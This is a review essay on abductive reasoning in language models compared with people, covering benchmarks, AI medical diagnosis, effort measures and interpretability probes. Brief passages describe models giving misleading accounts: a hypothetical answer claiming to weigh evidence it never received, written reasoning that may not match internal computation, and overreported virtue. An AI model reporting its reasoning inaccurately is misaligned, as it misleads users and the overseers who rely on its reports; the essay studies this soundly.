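The abduction answer key can also count a hypothesis as an explanation when it doesn't explain the observation. Suppose that all waterproof things are sold at the shop and that these shoes are not waterproof. The expected explanation is that the shoes are not sold there. This hypothesis and the rule do imply that the shoes are not waterproof, but nobody would say that they are not waterproof because the shop doesn't sell them.

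Abe and colleagues report a humanlike belief bias in both tasks. However, they sorted the problems by whether the rule agreed with common sense, so the result doesn't show that the models favored believable *conclusions*, as the people tested by Evans and colleagues did. The rule "All people that had a fun time are smiling" counted as believable, and a rule that everything made in a sweet restaurant is spicy did not. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 47% of the abduction problems with a believable rule and 35% of those with an unbelievable one, a difference of eight problems out of 66. For Llama 3 70B with examples, the only configuration that did well, the difference was one problem.

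These results come from old models, including a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Answers were limited to ten tokens, so no model could reason in writing first. Abe and colleagues expect people to find abduction easier than deduction, but they didn't test any people.

Salimi and colleagues found the same order when they pooled the results of three earlier studies. Median accuracy was 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 29% for induction. Each result came from a different combination of model, method and dataset, so the medians may reflect how hard the particular tests were more than how hard each kind of reasoning is.

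### Choosing an explanation and coming up with one

Salimi and colleagues ran their own tests of both stages of abduction. When given options to choose from, the best models came fairly close to the average person on three of the four tests with human scores. GPT-5.4 scored 88.0% on e-CARE, a test of everyday causes, compared with 92.0% for people. On True Detective, a set of detective puzzles, it scored 42.9%, compared with 47.0% for the average human solver, though the best solvers score above 80%.

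The exception was a set of murder mysteries from a test called MuSR, on which people average 92.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.8%, and the much older GPT-4o scored 68.0%. Guessing between the two suspects gives 50%. Every model received the same short, direct instruction, which may not have suited all of them equally well. The stories are also long and their clues are scattered, so a model has to find the relevant observations before it can explain them.

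The clearest comparison of the two stages comes from DDXPlus, a set of simulated patients. In one version of the task, the model ranks diseases from a list, and in the other it names them itself. The table shows how often the right disease was among a model's first three.

| Model | Ranking a list | Naming diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 59.0% |
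| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |

All eleven models scored 36 to 48 points lower without the list. A list helps by showing the model diseases it might not have considered and by ruling out thousands of others. But part of the gap may come from the marking. A language model compared the answers with the key and was told to be strict, so it could have marked a correct diagnosis wrong if the name was broader or less common than the one in the key.

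Models are not always weak at coming up with explanations. In the UNcommonsense test, a model has to explain how an ordinary situation led to an unlikely outcome. GPT-5.4's explanations beat those of crowd workers in 84% of comparisons, and beat improved versions of the workers' explanations in 61.5%. The judge was again a language model, which may prefer the way models write. Still, a model that could only choose among other people's ideas would probably not do so well.

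### A patient who reveals only what the doctor asks about

The strongest evidence against the claim that models are weak at abduction comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, according to Park Jeong-min (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. Physicians were right 36% of the time with access to textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without it. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

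*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. The diagnostician, a person or a system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis, which they can do only once. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case. In a pilot, it answered "not available" instead, which gave away that the diagnostician was following the wrong line of inquiry.

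Another model then scores the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same. A diagnosis can therefore count as correct even when differences in wording or detail would make it fail a strict comparison of disease names.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that would best distinguish between those conditions. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. The fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

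In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons that a patient could find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed this, at a total cost of $795.

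However, the panel was not the main reason for the high scores. In this earlier version, o3 was right 78.6% of the time with only a short prompt, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4o. The panel raised o3's score to 81.9%, and combining several panels raised it to 85.5%. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with physicians. The 21 physicians in the earlier version were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. The later study let some physicians look things up, and the system's lead remained large. None of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex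 Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that a simulation doesn't establish any benefit to patients.

### Why both results can hold

The results differ partly because the tests used different models. GPT-4's performance in 2023, when it answered in ten tokens, is little evidence of how a reasoning model performs when it can write at length and take many turns. The tasks also make different demands.

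One difference is that the problems about shoes require no knowledge, whereas no one can diagnose a rare disease they have never heard of. Nori and colleagues attribute the system's success largely to the breadth of medicine that models have absorbed, which no single doctor could master. The physicians' rise from 22% to 36% with reference works also suggests that missing knowledge held them back. The system's lead is therefore weaker evidence that models would weigh explanations better than physicians who knew the same facts. Recall of published cases is a less likely explanation for the lead, because in the earlier version the system did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

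The chance to gather evidence matters even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose that two diseases are the only candidates, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Always choosing the likelier one is the best policy, and it is right 60% of the time. Now suppose that a blood test comes back positive in 90% of patients with the first disease and 10% of patients with the second. Someone who orders the test and follows the result will be right in

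$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

of cases. The same reasoner scores 60% on a fixed set of facts and 90% with one well-chosen test. ART and the shoe problems offer no such test, so on an ambiguous problem even the best answer may not match the key.

One setting of MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly while spending about $2,400 per case. The physicians spent $2,963 per case and were right 19.9% of the time. They could also order whatever they liked, so more evidence alone doesn't explain the system's lead. The physicians asked for less helpful information or used what they received less well.

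Another medical study appears to contradict Microsoft's. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and scored each step separately. The models did worst at listing the possible diagnoses and choosing tests. Every model failed at listing the diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to the medical research summary site 2 Minute Medicine. Yet when they had all the relevant information, all of them named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to the hospital group Mass General Brigham.

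"Failure" here means anything short of a fully correct answer, so a list that omitted one disease could fail. Microsoft's test doesn't score the early list, so a system can start with the wrong three diseases, order a medical test that rules them out, and still finish with a perfect score. Both studies are therefore compatible with the gap in DDXPlus between naming diseases and ranking them.

### When several explanations are reasonable

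The *New England Journal* cases have an established diagnosis, but the answer key for Jenny's untidy house records only what crowd workers found plausible. A model could explain both observations by proposing that a large bird flew in through the window and threw things about while looking for a way out, even though burglars may be the better guess.

More observations reduce this problem but don't always remove it. *GEAR* (2025) took 17,835 hypotheses that each fitted between one and four observations, and checked them against up to four more. Each additional check eliminated some hypotheses, but others passed all four and still made different predictions. On problems modelled on the blicket machine, the remaining hypotheses made on average about 1.5 different predictions for each new case. A test that accepts only one hypothesis would reject others that fit the same evidence.

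This may be why two similar tests in the survey by Salimi and colleagues gave such different results. In both, the model reads some rules and supplies something missing that would explain an observation. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on AbductionRules, where the expected answer is short and tightly constrained, but only 21.5% on ProofWriter, where several different facts could explain the observation.

Researchers sometimes score a model's explanation by its similarity to a reference explanation instead of marking it right or wrong, but similarity is a poor measure of quality. On UNcommonsense, DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations were the closest in meaning to the reference explanations, yet they beat the crowd workers' explanations in only 54.5% of comparisons, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4's.

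A single keyed answer also doesn't show how confident the model was. One model might give the thief a probability of 55% and the bird 45%, while another gives the thief 100%. Both get full marks, but only the first is in a position to switch to the bird if Jenny finds feathers on the carpet.

### Accepting any answer that works

A program can check a proposed hypothesis by working out what it would imply, instead of comparing it with an answer key. Deveci and colleagues do this in the ArgGYM tasks that ask a model to construct an argument. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) applies the method to abduction, with problems based on the Gene Ontology, a curated knowledge base of what gene products do.

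Each problem contains facts and default rules. In some problems, a conclusion no longer follows because a fact or a rule is missing, and the model has to supply one that restores it. In others, an observation contradicts something the rules predict, and the model has to propose an exception. Let $E$ be the set of all predictions before the model's change and $E'$ the set afterwards. If $q$ is the prediction that failed, the program accepts an exception when

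$$E \setminus E' = \{q\},$$

that is, when the change removes $q$ and no other prediction.

Six recent models tried 336 of these problems in two prompt formats. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them in both. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all 336 in one format but only 133 in the other, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 273 and 38. Of the 1,054 failures, 652 didn't provide an admissible answer in the required form and 366 hit the length limit. Only 36 were well-formed hypotheses that didn't do what the problem asked. Most of DeepSeek's failures had to do with the form of the answer, so its score of 38 doesn't show that it can't reason abductively.

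The perfect scores don't show much either, because simple repair programs with no understanding of biology also solved all 336 problems. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a theory in which birds fly and an observation of a penguin that doesn't. Exempting all birds fails the test, because it removes the correct predictions about other birds. The sensible revision is to exempt penguins, but exempting only the observed penguin also passes, even though the theory will then wrongly predict that the next penguin flies.

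They are developing a harder version in which each problem includes other cases that the exception should cover. If $T$ is the set of predictions about those cases, the condition becomes

$$E \setminus E' = \{q\} \cup T.$$

An exception for one penguin would now fail, and so would an exception for all birds. The model would have to use the evidence in the problem to work out which cases belong together. That is closer to explaining why the first penguin didn't fly. Cooper and colleagues have not yet tested any models on this version.

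## Do people and models reach the answer in the same way?

Two reasoners can arrive at the same explanation in very different ways. Psychologists can't observe reasoning directly, so they often use response time as a clue. A problem that takes people longer probably demands more mental work. Reasoning models write more before answering some questions than others, so researchers can use the number of tokens as a similar clue.

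### Response times and token counts

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, compared these two measures on 160 story problems from ART. Each of 120 people answered 40 problems as quickly as they could while remaining accurate, so about 30 people answered each problem. Eight models got similar instructions. Seven were reasoning models. Arthur added "let's think step by step" to the prompt for the eighth, DeepSeek-V3, because it was not a reasoning model.

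People need more time for a longer problem simply because there is more to read. In this experiment, the correlation between a problem's length and the average response time was 0.67. A model may also write more about a longer problem, for instance by restating it. Arthur therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that length can account for. If $x$ is human response time, $y$ the model's token count and $z$ the length of the problem (all as logarithms), it is

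$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If a model's token count had a correlation of 0.5 with length and no other connection to human response time, the ordinary correlation between tokens and time would still be about $0.67 \times 0.5 \approx 0.33$, but the numerator above would be zero. A positive partial correlation means that when a problem takes people longer than its length predicts, the model also tends to write more than its length predicts.

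| Model | Partial correlation with human time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 | 88.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 | 83.8% |

All eight correlations are statistically significant. The highest is 0.55, so GPT-OSS-120B's token counts explain about 30% of the variation in human time that length does not. Arthur estimates that this is 35% of what any predictor could explain, given the noise in the human averages.

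It is less clear that training a model to reason makes its effort more humanlike. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so these two models are the closest comparison. The difference between their correlations, 0.33 and 0.20, was not significant. Arthur used a test that treats the correlations as coming from separate samples, although both use the same problems and people. A test that allowed for this overlap might have detected a difference.

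These figures come from one run per model at temperature 0. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 1, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to about 0.55. Averaging reduces noise in a model's token counts, just as averaging over 30 people reduces noise in response times, so single runs probably understate the relationship.

### Shared mistakes

People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems that R1 got right, but 47.8% of the time on the 17 it got wrong. Arthur argues that if the models had memorised ART from their training data, they would have been nearly perfect, and that their systematic, humanlike errors suggest they reasoned about the problems.

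But faults in the answer key would produce the same pattern. In Arthur's sample problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." According to the key, Alec's phone rang during a performance. But the other option, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone, might also have needed covering up.

A few errors in the answer key would be enough to explain why people also scored poorly on the 17 problems R1 missed. Suppose people pick the better explanation 82.5% of the time on every problem, but the key is wrong for nine of those 17. People would then score 17.5% on the nine and 82.5% on the other eight, for an average of 48%. This is almost exactly what Arthur found, and it doesn't require people and R1 to share any weakness. Nine problems are less than 6% of the 160, and people disagreed with the key almost 9% of the time in the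 original tests of ART.

Another of Arthur's results counts against this explanation. On the hardest third of the problems for people, GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.8% with low reasoning effort and 69.2% with high. More reasoning shouldn't make a model agree more often with a wrong answer key, so the key is probably right for many of the hard problems. Asking careful readers to judge the problems that models miss, without time pressure, would test this directly, but Arthur doesn't report such a test.

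A test with two options is poorly suited to finding shared errors, even if its answer key is perfect. Each problem has only one wrong answer, so a person and a model that both get it wrong always give the same answer, whatever their reasons.

The result about time is more secure. When Arthur used only the cases that both people and the model got right, the correlations did not change significantly. But any system that keeps comparing explanations until one is clearly ahead would slow down when two are nearly equal, and many different procedures work this way.

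### The cost of thinking and its critics

Arthur was following *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), which compared R1's token counts with human response times on seven kinds of problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. The 0.97 figure is based on only seven pairs of averages.

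The journal that published the study later published three letters criticising it. Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that correlated behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism. Presumably both take longer to travel further, but nobody would infer that the car has wings. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim concerns the "rational" level, where two systems can spend effort on the same problems without going through the same steps. They thereby defend the correlation but concede that it can't show that people and models reach their answers in the same way.

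In the second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote, and in one condition removed its reasoning altogether. This had little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, though people took longer over the two-digit sums.

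If the extra tokens don't improve the answers, they may not reflect how much thinking a problem requires. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more on harder problems because they learned from training examples in which harder problems had longer solutions. But we can't tell from easy problems whether reasoning helps, because the model would have got them right anyway. GPT-OSS-20B's gain on the hardest ART problems suggests that reasoning helps where there is room for improvement.

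Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings and found almost the same correlation with the time people took at each setting. They take this as a sign that the relationship is a stable result of training. However, the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, and Hu and Wang had said in advance that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative in that case.

Their results on arithmetic are more useful. People took longer on additions that required carrying when the numbers were written as numerals, but not reliably longer when they were written as words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern, while the smaller model's did not. The harder version of a problem produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, including most of those between one-digit and two-digit numbers. The 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three nearly identical settings, so the evidence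 is weaker than that count suggests, but it still counts against the idea that models write at length about everything.

### What happens when one model copies another

Developers often train a smaller model to copy text from a stronger one. This practice, called distillation, allows a more direct test of the idea that models imitate the length of solutions. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested R1, six smaller models trained on its reasoning, and the ordinary models those six were made from.

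| Models | Average correlation with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six models before copying R1 | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same six after copying R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The six copies became more accurate, but their effort correlated less with the time people took. Copying long solutions to hard problems is therefore not enough to make a model's effort humanlike, and a model can get better at solving problems while its effort becomes less like a person's.

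The table doesn't support a conclusion as strong as Hu and colleagues' claim that humanlike effort emerges from reinforcement learning, in which R1 tried out solutions and received a reward for correct answers. V3 is nearly as close to people as R1, and the ordinary models aren't far behind. Much of the similarity therefore exists before any such training, and could come from human text, the structure of the problems, or both.

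### Does the written reasoning do the work?

A token count measures thinking only if the text is related to how the model reaches its answer. In the third reply to de Varda and colleagues, Hu questioned whether it is, since the written steps might help the model produce later text without describing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues answered that they don't need the text to describe that computation accurately, just as psychologists don't assume that people accurately describe their own thinking.

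Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches an answer by looking inside the model. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, tracked which answer R1's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) already pointed to while it was still writing. On easier tasks, the text often showed more deliberation than the activations did, especially early on. But signs of reconsidering, such as "Wait", tended to occur in responses where the model was actually uncertain, so the text does partly reflect the model's internal processing.

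Another approach is to delete part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *The illusion of reasoning* (2026), researchers removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 13 models. This changed MiniMax-M2.5's answer in 37% of cases. It changed Kimi K2.5's answer on mathematics in only 1%, although reasoning as a whole improved Kimi's accuracy by 94 percentage points. Kimi's accuracy clearly depended on writing out some reasoning, but single sentences were rarely essential, perhaps because others repeated or implied the same step. Such repetition may also explain why models do almost as well with half of their reasoning cut out, a finding Quanta Magazine (2026) describes, just as a person could lose half of a page of notes and still finish a calculation.

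Token counts also don't measure what the text contains. A study of more than 170,000 reasoning traces from open models, covered by the technology site The Decoder, found that models relied heavily on simple default strategies as tasks got harder. So a model that writes twice as much may not have considered twice as many explanations.

### Why more reasoning can help or hurt

Chain-of-thought reasoning brought weaker models closer to the causal norm in the collider problems, but it often lowered accuracy on default rules. No study has established why the effects differ, though differences between the tasks may explain it.

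In the collider problems, the answer depends on the other cause, the effect and the strength of each link. A model that answers with a single number has to combine these without writing anything down, while intermediate text lets it combine them in stages. This could also explain why a short chain of thought helped models keep the right answer when choosing a candidate after one loses priority, since they have to set aside the withdrawn statement and then compare three scores.

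"Birds fly, and Tweety is a bird" needs no such calculation. The model is expected to accept that Tweety flies unless it has a reason not to, and if it keeps writing, it may find one. It might recall that penguins and ostriches don't fly, and decide that the conclusion doesn't follow. It would then be suppressing its own inference, much as Byrne's participants did when the experimenter mentioned the library's opening hours. Many step-by-step arguments in the training text may also be proofs, so asking a model to reason step by step could lead it to apply the standards of deduction.

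If this is right, chain of thought could make models *more* like people in both tasks. Cummins found that people hesitate to draw an inference when they know of many exceptions to the rule. Rehder's account of the collider problems implies that people get closer to the norm when they take longer. The lower score in the default task would then be due to the experts' answer key rather than worse reasoning.

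Part of the difference may come from how the models were selected. The average drop of 11 points on default rules covers models chosen for scoring above 75% without a chain of thought, and such models have more room to fall than to rise. GPT-4o, which started lower than Claude 3 Opus, improved on the same problems. A better test would be to count how often a model mentions an exception just before it rejects a default, then delete the sentence that mentions the exception and see whether the model accepts the conclusion.

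### Looking inside a model as it revises

When a model keeps a conclusion after losing one reason for it, it may have weighed the remaining evidence or repeated its first answer. Park and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by interfering with attention, which lets a model use earlier parts of a text while processing later ones. They blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the original evidence, to the model's first answer, or to both.

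In the candidate problems where the answer should stay the same, blocking the first answer made almost no difference, while blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12 points. This suggests that when the models got these problems right, they were using the scores rather than just repeating their first answer. But neither kind of blocking had much effect on the logic problems.

The bAbI problems show why a small effect is hard to interpret. Blocking the evidence lowered performance by 7 points and blocking the first answer lowered it by 9, but blocking both lowered it by 39. The models seem to have been able to get the information from either place, so when one was blocked they could use the other. They may also reach the answer through parts of the text that the researchers left unblocked, so Park and colleagues don't claim to have found how models revise. Training improved revision a great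 deal but made most models less sensitive to the blocking, which could mean either that they had learned to reassess the evidence or that they had learned the regularities of the task.

In *RULEBREAKERS*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025) examined the probabilities behind models' answers to problems like the one about Anna in Paris. All six open models were less confident when they wrongly accepted the conclusion of such a problem than when they rightly accepted a conclusion of the same form. Llama 3 8B's average confidence was 77% in the first case and 90% in the second. The factual contradiction therefore had some influence on the models even when it didn't change their answers.

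For most of the other models the difference was only a few points, so it is weak evidence of knowledge and doesn't show that they had the correct answer internally. Chan and colleagues also measured how much weight each model gave to the premise that states where Anna is. The two Llama models gave it the most weight and scored best, but Gemma 2 27B also gave it a lot of weight and scored worst. Evidently, a model can give the relevant fact a lot of weight and still answer according to the logical form.

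### Do models only appear to reason abductively?

Floridi and colleagues hold that a model reproduces the form of human explanations without testing hypotheses, so they would not expect better measurements of this kind to reveal abduction.

Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then says that, based on the user's description, the battery is the most likely cause. The user has described nothing except the cold. The phrase is a typical way to end such an answer, and it gives the impression that the model weighed evidence it never had. Because the exchange is made up, it illustrates what imitation would look like but doesn't show how often models do this.

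They also predict that a model relying on imitation will favour a familiar diagnosis when the case is unusual, and will offer an explanation when the evidence doesn't yet support one, which they call "over-abduction". OpenAI's o3 made the first mistake with the patient who had drunk hand sanitizer. But it diagnosed most of the very hard medical cases correctly, by choosing what to ask and which tests to order.

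Floridi and colleagues have two answers to results like this. They argue that high scores can come from patterns absorbed in training, as with a student who has seen many worked solutions. They also argue that a model which gets information from outside has help from another system, so the checking isn't its own. The second argument is too broad, because it would also mean that doctors who need a laboratory to confirm a diagnosis aren't doing their own checking. The first may be true in any given case, but no score could count against it if every success is attributed to absorbed patterns and every failure to a lack of understanding.

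The most serious objection is that the way developers train a system doesn't settle what it computes. Suppose a case report lists a patient's symptoms and test results and then names the disease. A model could predict the name from superficial associations. It could also work out which disease would produce those findings, which would give better predictions where the associations mislead. Similarly, evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and this produced, among other things, brains that test hypotheses.

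Reasoning models weaken the argument further, because their developers also reward them for correct answers. Floridi and colleagues reply that such a model still produces one token after another, and that it produces its private notes the same way. This is true of its output, but a person writing a diagnosis also produces one word after another.

The objection shows only that we have to study what happens between the prompt and the answer to find out whether models test hypotheses. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* (2026) suggests looking at why a system accepts a conclusion. On this view, the system infers the conclusion only if it accepts it *because* the premise is a good reason for it. Suppose that in some dataset, two sentences contradict each other exactly when the first contains a negation and the second doesn't. A model that checks only for the negation will be as accurate on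 this dataset as someone who understands contradiction, but it makes no inference in this sense. We could tell the two apart by rewording the sentences to change the negation but keep the meaning.

The same standard, applied strictly, would disqualify people who infer rain from wet grass out of habit, so a fair test has to compare models with what people actually do.

### Telling imitation from shared constraints

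People and models could spend similar effort on a problem because models learned from human text, or because both have limited resources and face the same problems. These explanations predict different results when the amount people write about a problem doesn't match the time they need to solve it. For example, people can see at once that a remark was rude but may need a paragraph to explain why, while other judgments take them a long time but leave little to write down. In such cases, models' token counts should follow the length of written explanations if models imitate text, but should follow people's response times if models face similar constraints.

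A model that learned only from rewards, without ever seeing human explanations, would be an even clearer case. If it still needed more reasoning for the same problems as people do, imitation couldn't explain the similarity. R1 doesn't qualify because it was built from V3, which had already learned from human text.

Researchers could also limit how long people and models reason, then compare their errors. Rehder's account of the collider problems implies that people under time pressure should make more Markov violations, because they imagine fewer situations. If models work under a similar limit, cutting their reasoning short should increase Markov violations more than it increases other errors. The stories should use new causes and effects so that a model can't rely on published descriptions of the bias.

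Internal measurements could help because they aren't written down in text that a model could copy. In one study, researchers tracked how a model's confidence in each answer changed from layer to layer, and compared this with people's response times and mouse movements. The Decoder reports that the study showed parallels with human thinking. A similar test for abduction could use a model whose activations represent both rain and the sprinkler before it answers. If weakening the representation of the sprinkler made the model more confident of rain, the sprinkler explanation would have influenced its judgment.

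## Studies in which models infer intentions and hidden causes from behaviour

In the problems so far, the hidden cause was rain, a disease or a missing rule. An overseer, a person or model that monitors another AI system, instead has to infer an agent's reasons from its actions. Psychologists call this attributional inference. Few studies have tested it in language models, and even fewer include human answers for comparison.

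### The player with the odd word

Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, had models play a party game with six players. Five players, the citizens, receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. In each round, every player describes their word in one sentence, without lying, and then the players vote to eliminate someone. The spy wins if they survive until two players remain or if three votes in a row end in a tie.

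The players ran on four models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x22B. There were three kinds of player. The simplest only described its word and voted. The second first formed a hypothesis about every player's role, including its own, and acted on it, so a player that hypothesized it was the spy would try to sound like the others. The third also guessed the other side's word. It used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to test the descriptions against its own word, and after each elimination tested its guess against what the eliminated player had said.

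In a tournament, the three kinds won 23, 33 and 41 of their 240 games as the spy (9.6%, 13.8% and 17.1%), with thirty games for each model and pairing. The difference between 33 and 41 could easily be chance. The pairings also favoured the third kind. Each kind of spy met only citizens of the other two kinds, so the third kind always faced less careful opponents, while the simplest kind always faced more careful ones. When all the spies faced the same GPT-4o-mini citizens, the third kind still did best, and its GPT-4o version won 10 of 30 games.

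If everyone had voted at random, the spy would have survived four eliminations about a third of the time. The spy's three win rates are all well below that, so the citizens usually found the spy. But the win rate mainly measures how well the spy blended in. Quan and colleagues' attributional score has a similar weakness. It rewards descriptions that resemble a definition of the citizens' word and the other players' descriptions, so a citizen can score well by describing its own word without knowing who the spy is. An "intention" in this game is also only one of two roles that the rules name in advance. No people played the game.

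### Motives that come to mind

People had already answered one of the questions that Wu and Shi (2026) asked a model in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. In that earlier experiment, 201 people read about Stephan, who works for an insurance company and learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In different versions, he keeps quiet or reports it to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. The participants wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of the answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, which is only four to eight of the about fifty people who read each version.

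Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model, completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version, and named a malicious motive at most once per version. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, the model named such a motive in 55% to 93% of completions. When the added sentence was about Stephan moving an armchair, it did so in 7% or less. The model could evidently use malice as an explanation, but it rarely did so unless the text suggested it. This resembles the gap between ranking diseases and naming them. The people in the earlier experiment never read about a grudge, so we don't know whether the model, after reading about one, attributed malice more often than people would.

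The model may have represented malice internally but learned not to mention it. To test this, Wu and Shi used a second story, in which a doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The model rated each possible motive, and just before each rating they also took a reading from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier they had trained on short texts about 70 everyday events. For both the ratings and the probe readings, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. The table gives both measures for the case where the doctor reports the fraud inside the clinic.

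| Motive | Reading from the activations | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model's rating of malice does not differ significantly from the probe's reading, so there is no sign that the model inferred more malice than it reported. Its praise, however, went well beyond what the probe found. The result for self-interest is less secure than the one for malice, because the probe may miss self-interest that the model has inferred. Adding a sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a job raised the model's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. Adding a reason for resentment raised the rating and the probe's reading of malice by about the same amount.

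Four recent Claude models also rated the reporting doctor as less intent on harm than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points on a six-point scale. The doctor and Stephan are fictional, so there is no way to check what they really wanted, and the differences could mean that people were too cynical rather than that the models were wrong.

### First impressions in court

People who judge an agent's conduct usually receive the evidence in pieces, and their first impression may affect how they read the rest. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, act as the court in historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. The study divided each transcript into pieces of evidence and revealed them over three rounds. The most incriminating evidence came first in the "prosecution" condition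 and last in the "defense" condition, but the court had seen the same evidence by the end of both.

For a juror who follows Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference. Let $\lambda$ be how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. For two independent pieces,

$$\text{odds of guilt afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \lambda_1 \times \lambda_2.$$

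If the odds start even, a witness has a $\lambda$ of 6, and a weak alibi has a $\lambda$ of ½, the odds end at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, in either order. A juror who discounts the second piece of evidence by taking the square root of its $\lambda$ would end with odds of $6 \times \sqrt{1/2} \approx 4.2$, or 81%, if the witness comes first, and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \sqrt{6} \approx 1.2$, or 55%, if the alibi does.

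Like this juror, all six models were more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models discount later evidence that contradicts a first impression. This would resemble the confirmation bias that Sadhu and colleagues reported in the conversations about default rules. But the models can only have discounted the later evidence partly, because conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence.

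The study's main table gives conviction rates after the first round. With the instruction to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases in the prosecution condition and 22% in the defense condition, and Llama 3.1 8B in 47% and 31%. Readers could easily overestimate the effect from these figures, because the two conditions had supplied different evidence by then and an ideal juror would show a large gap too. Only the gap that remains after the third round measures the bias. Cheng and colleagues plot that gap and describe it as significant.

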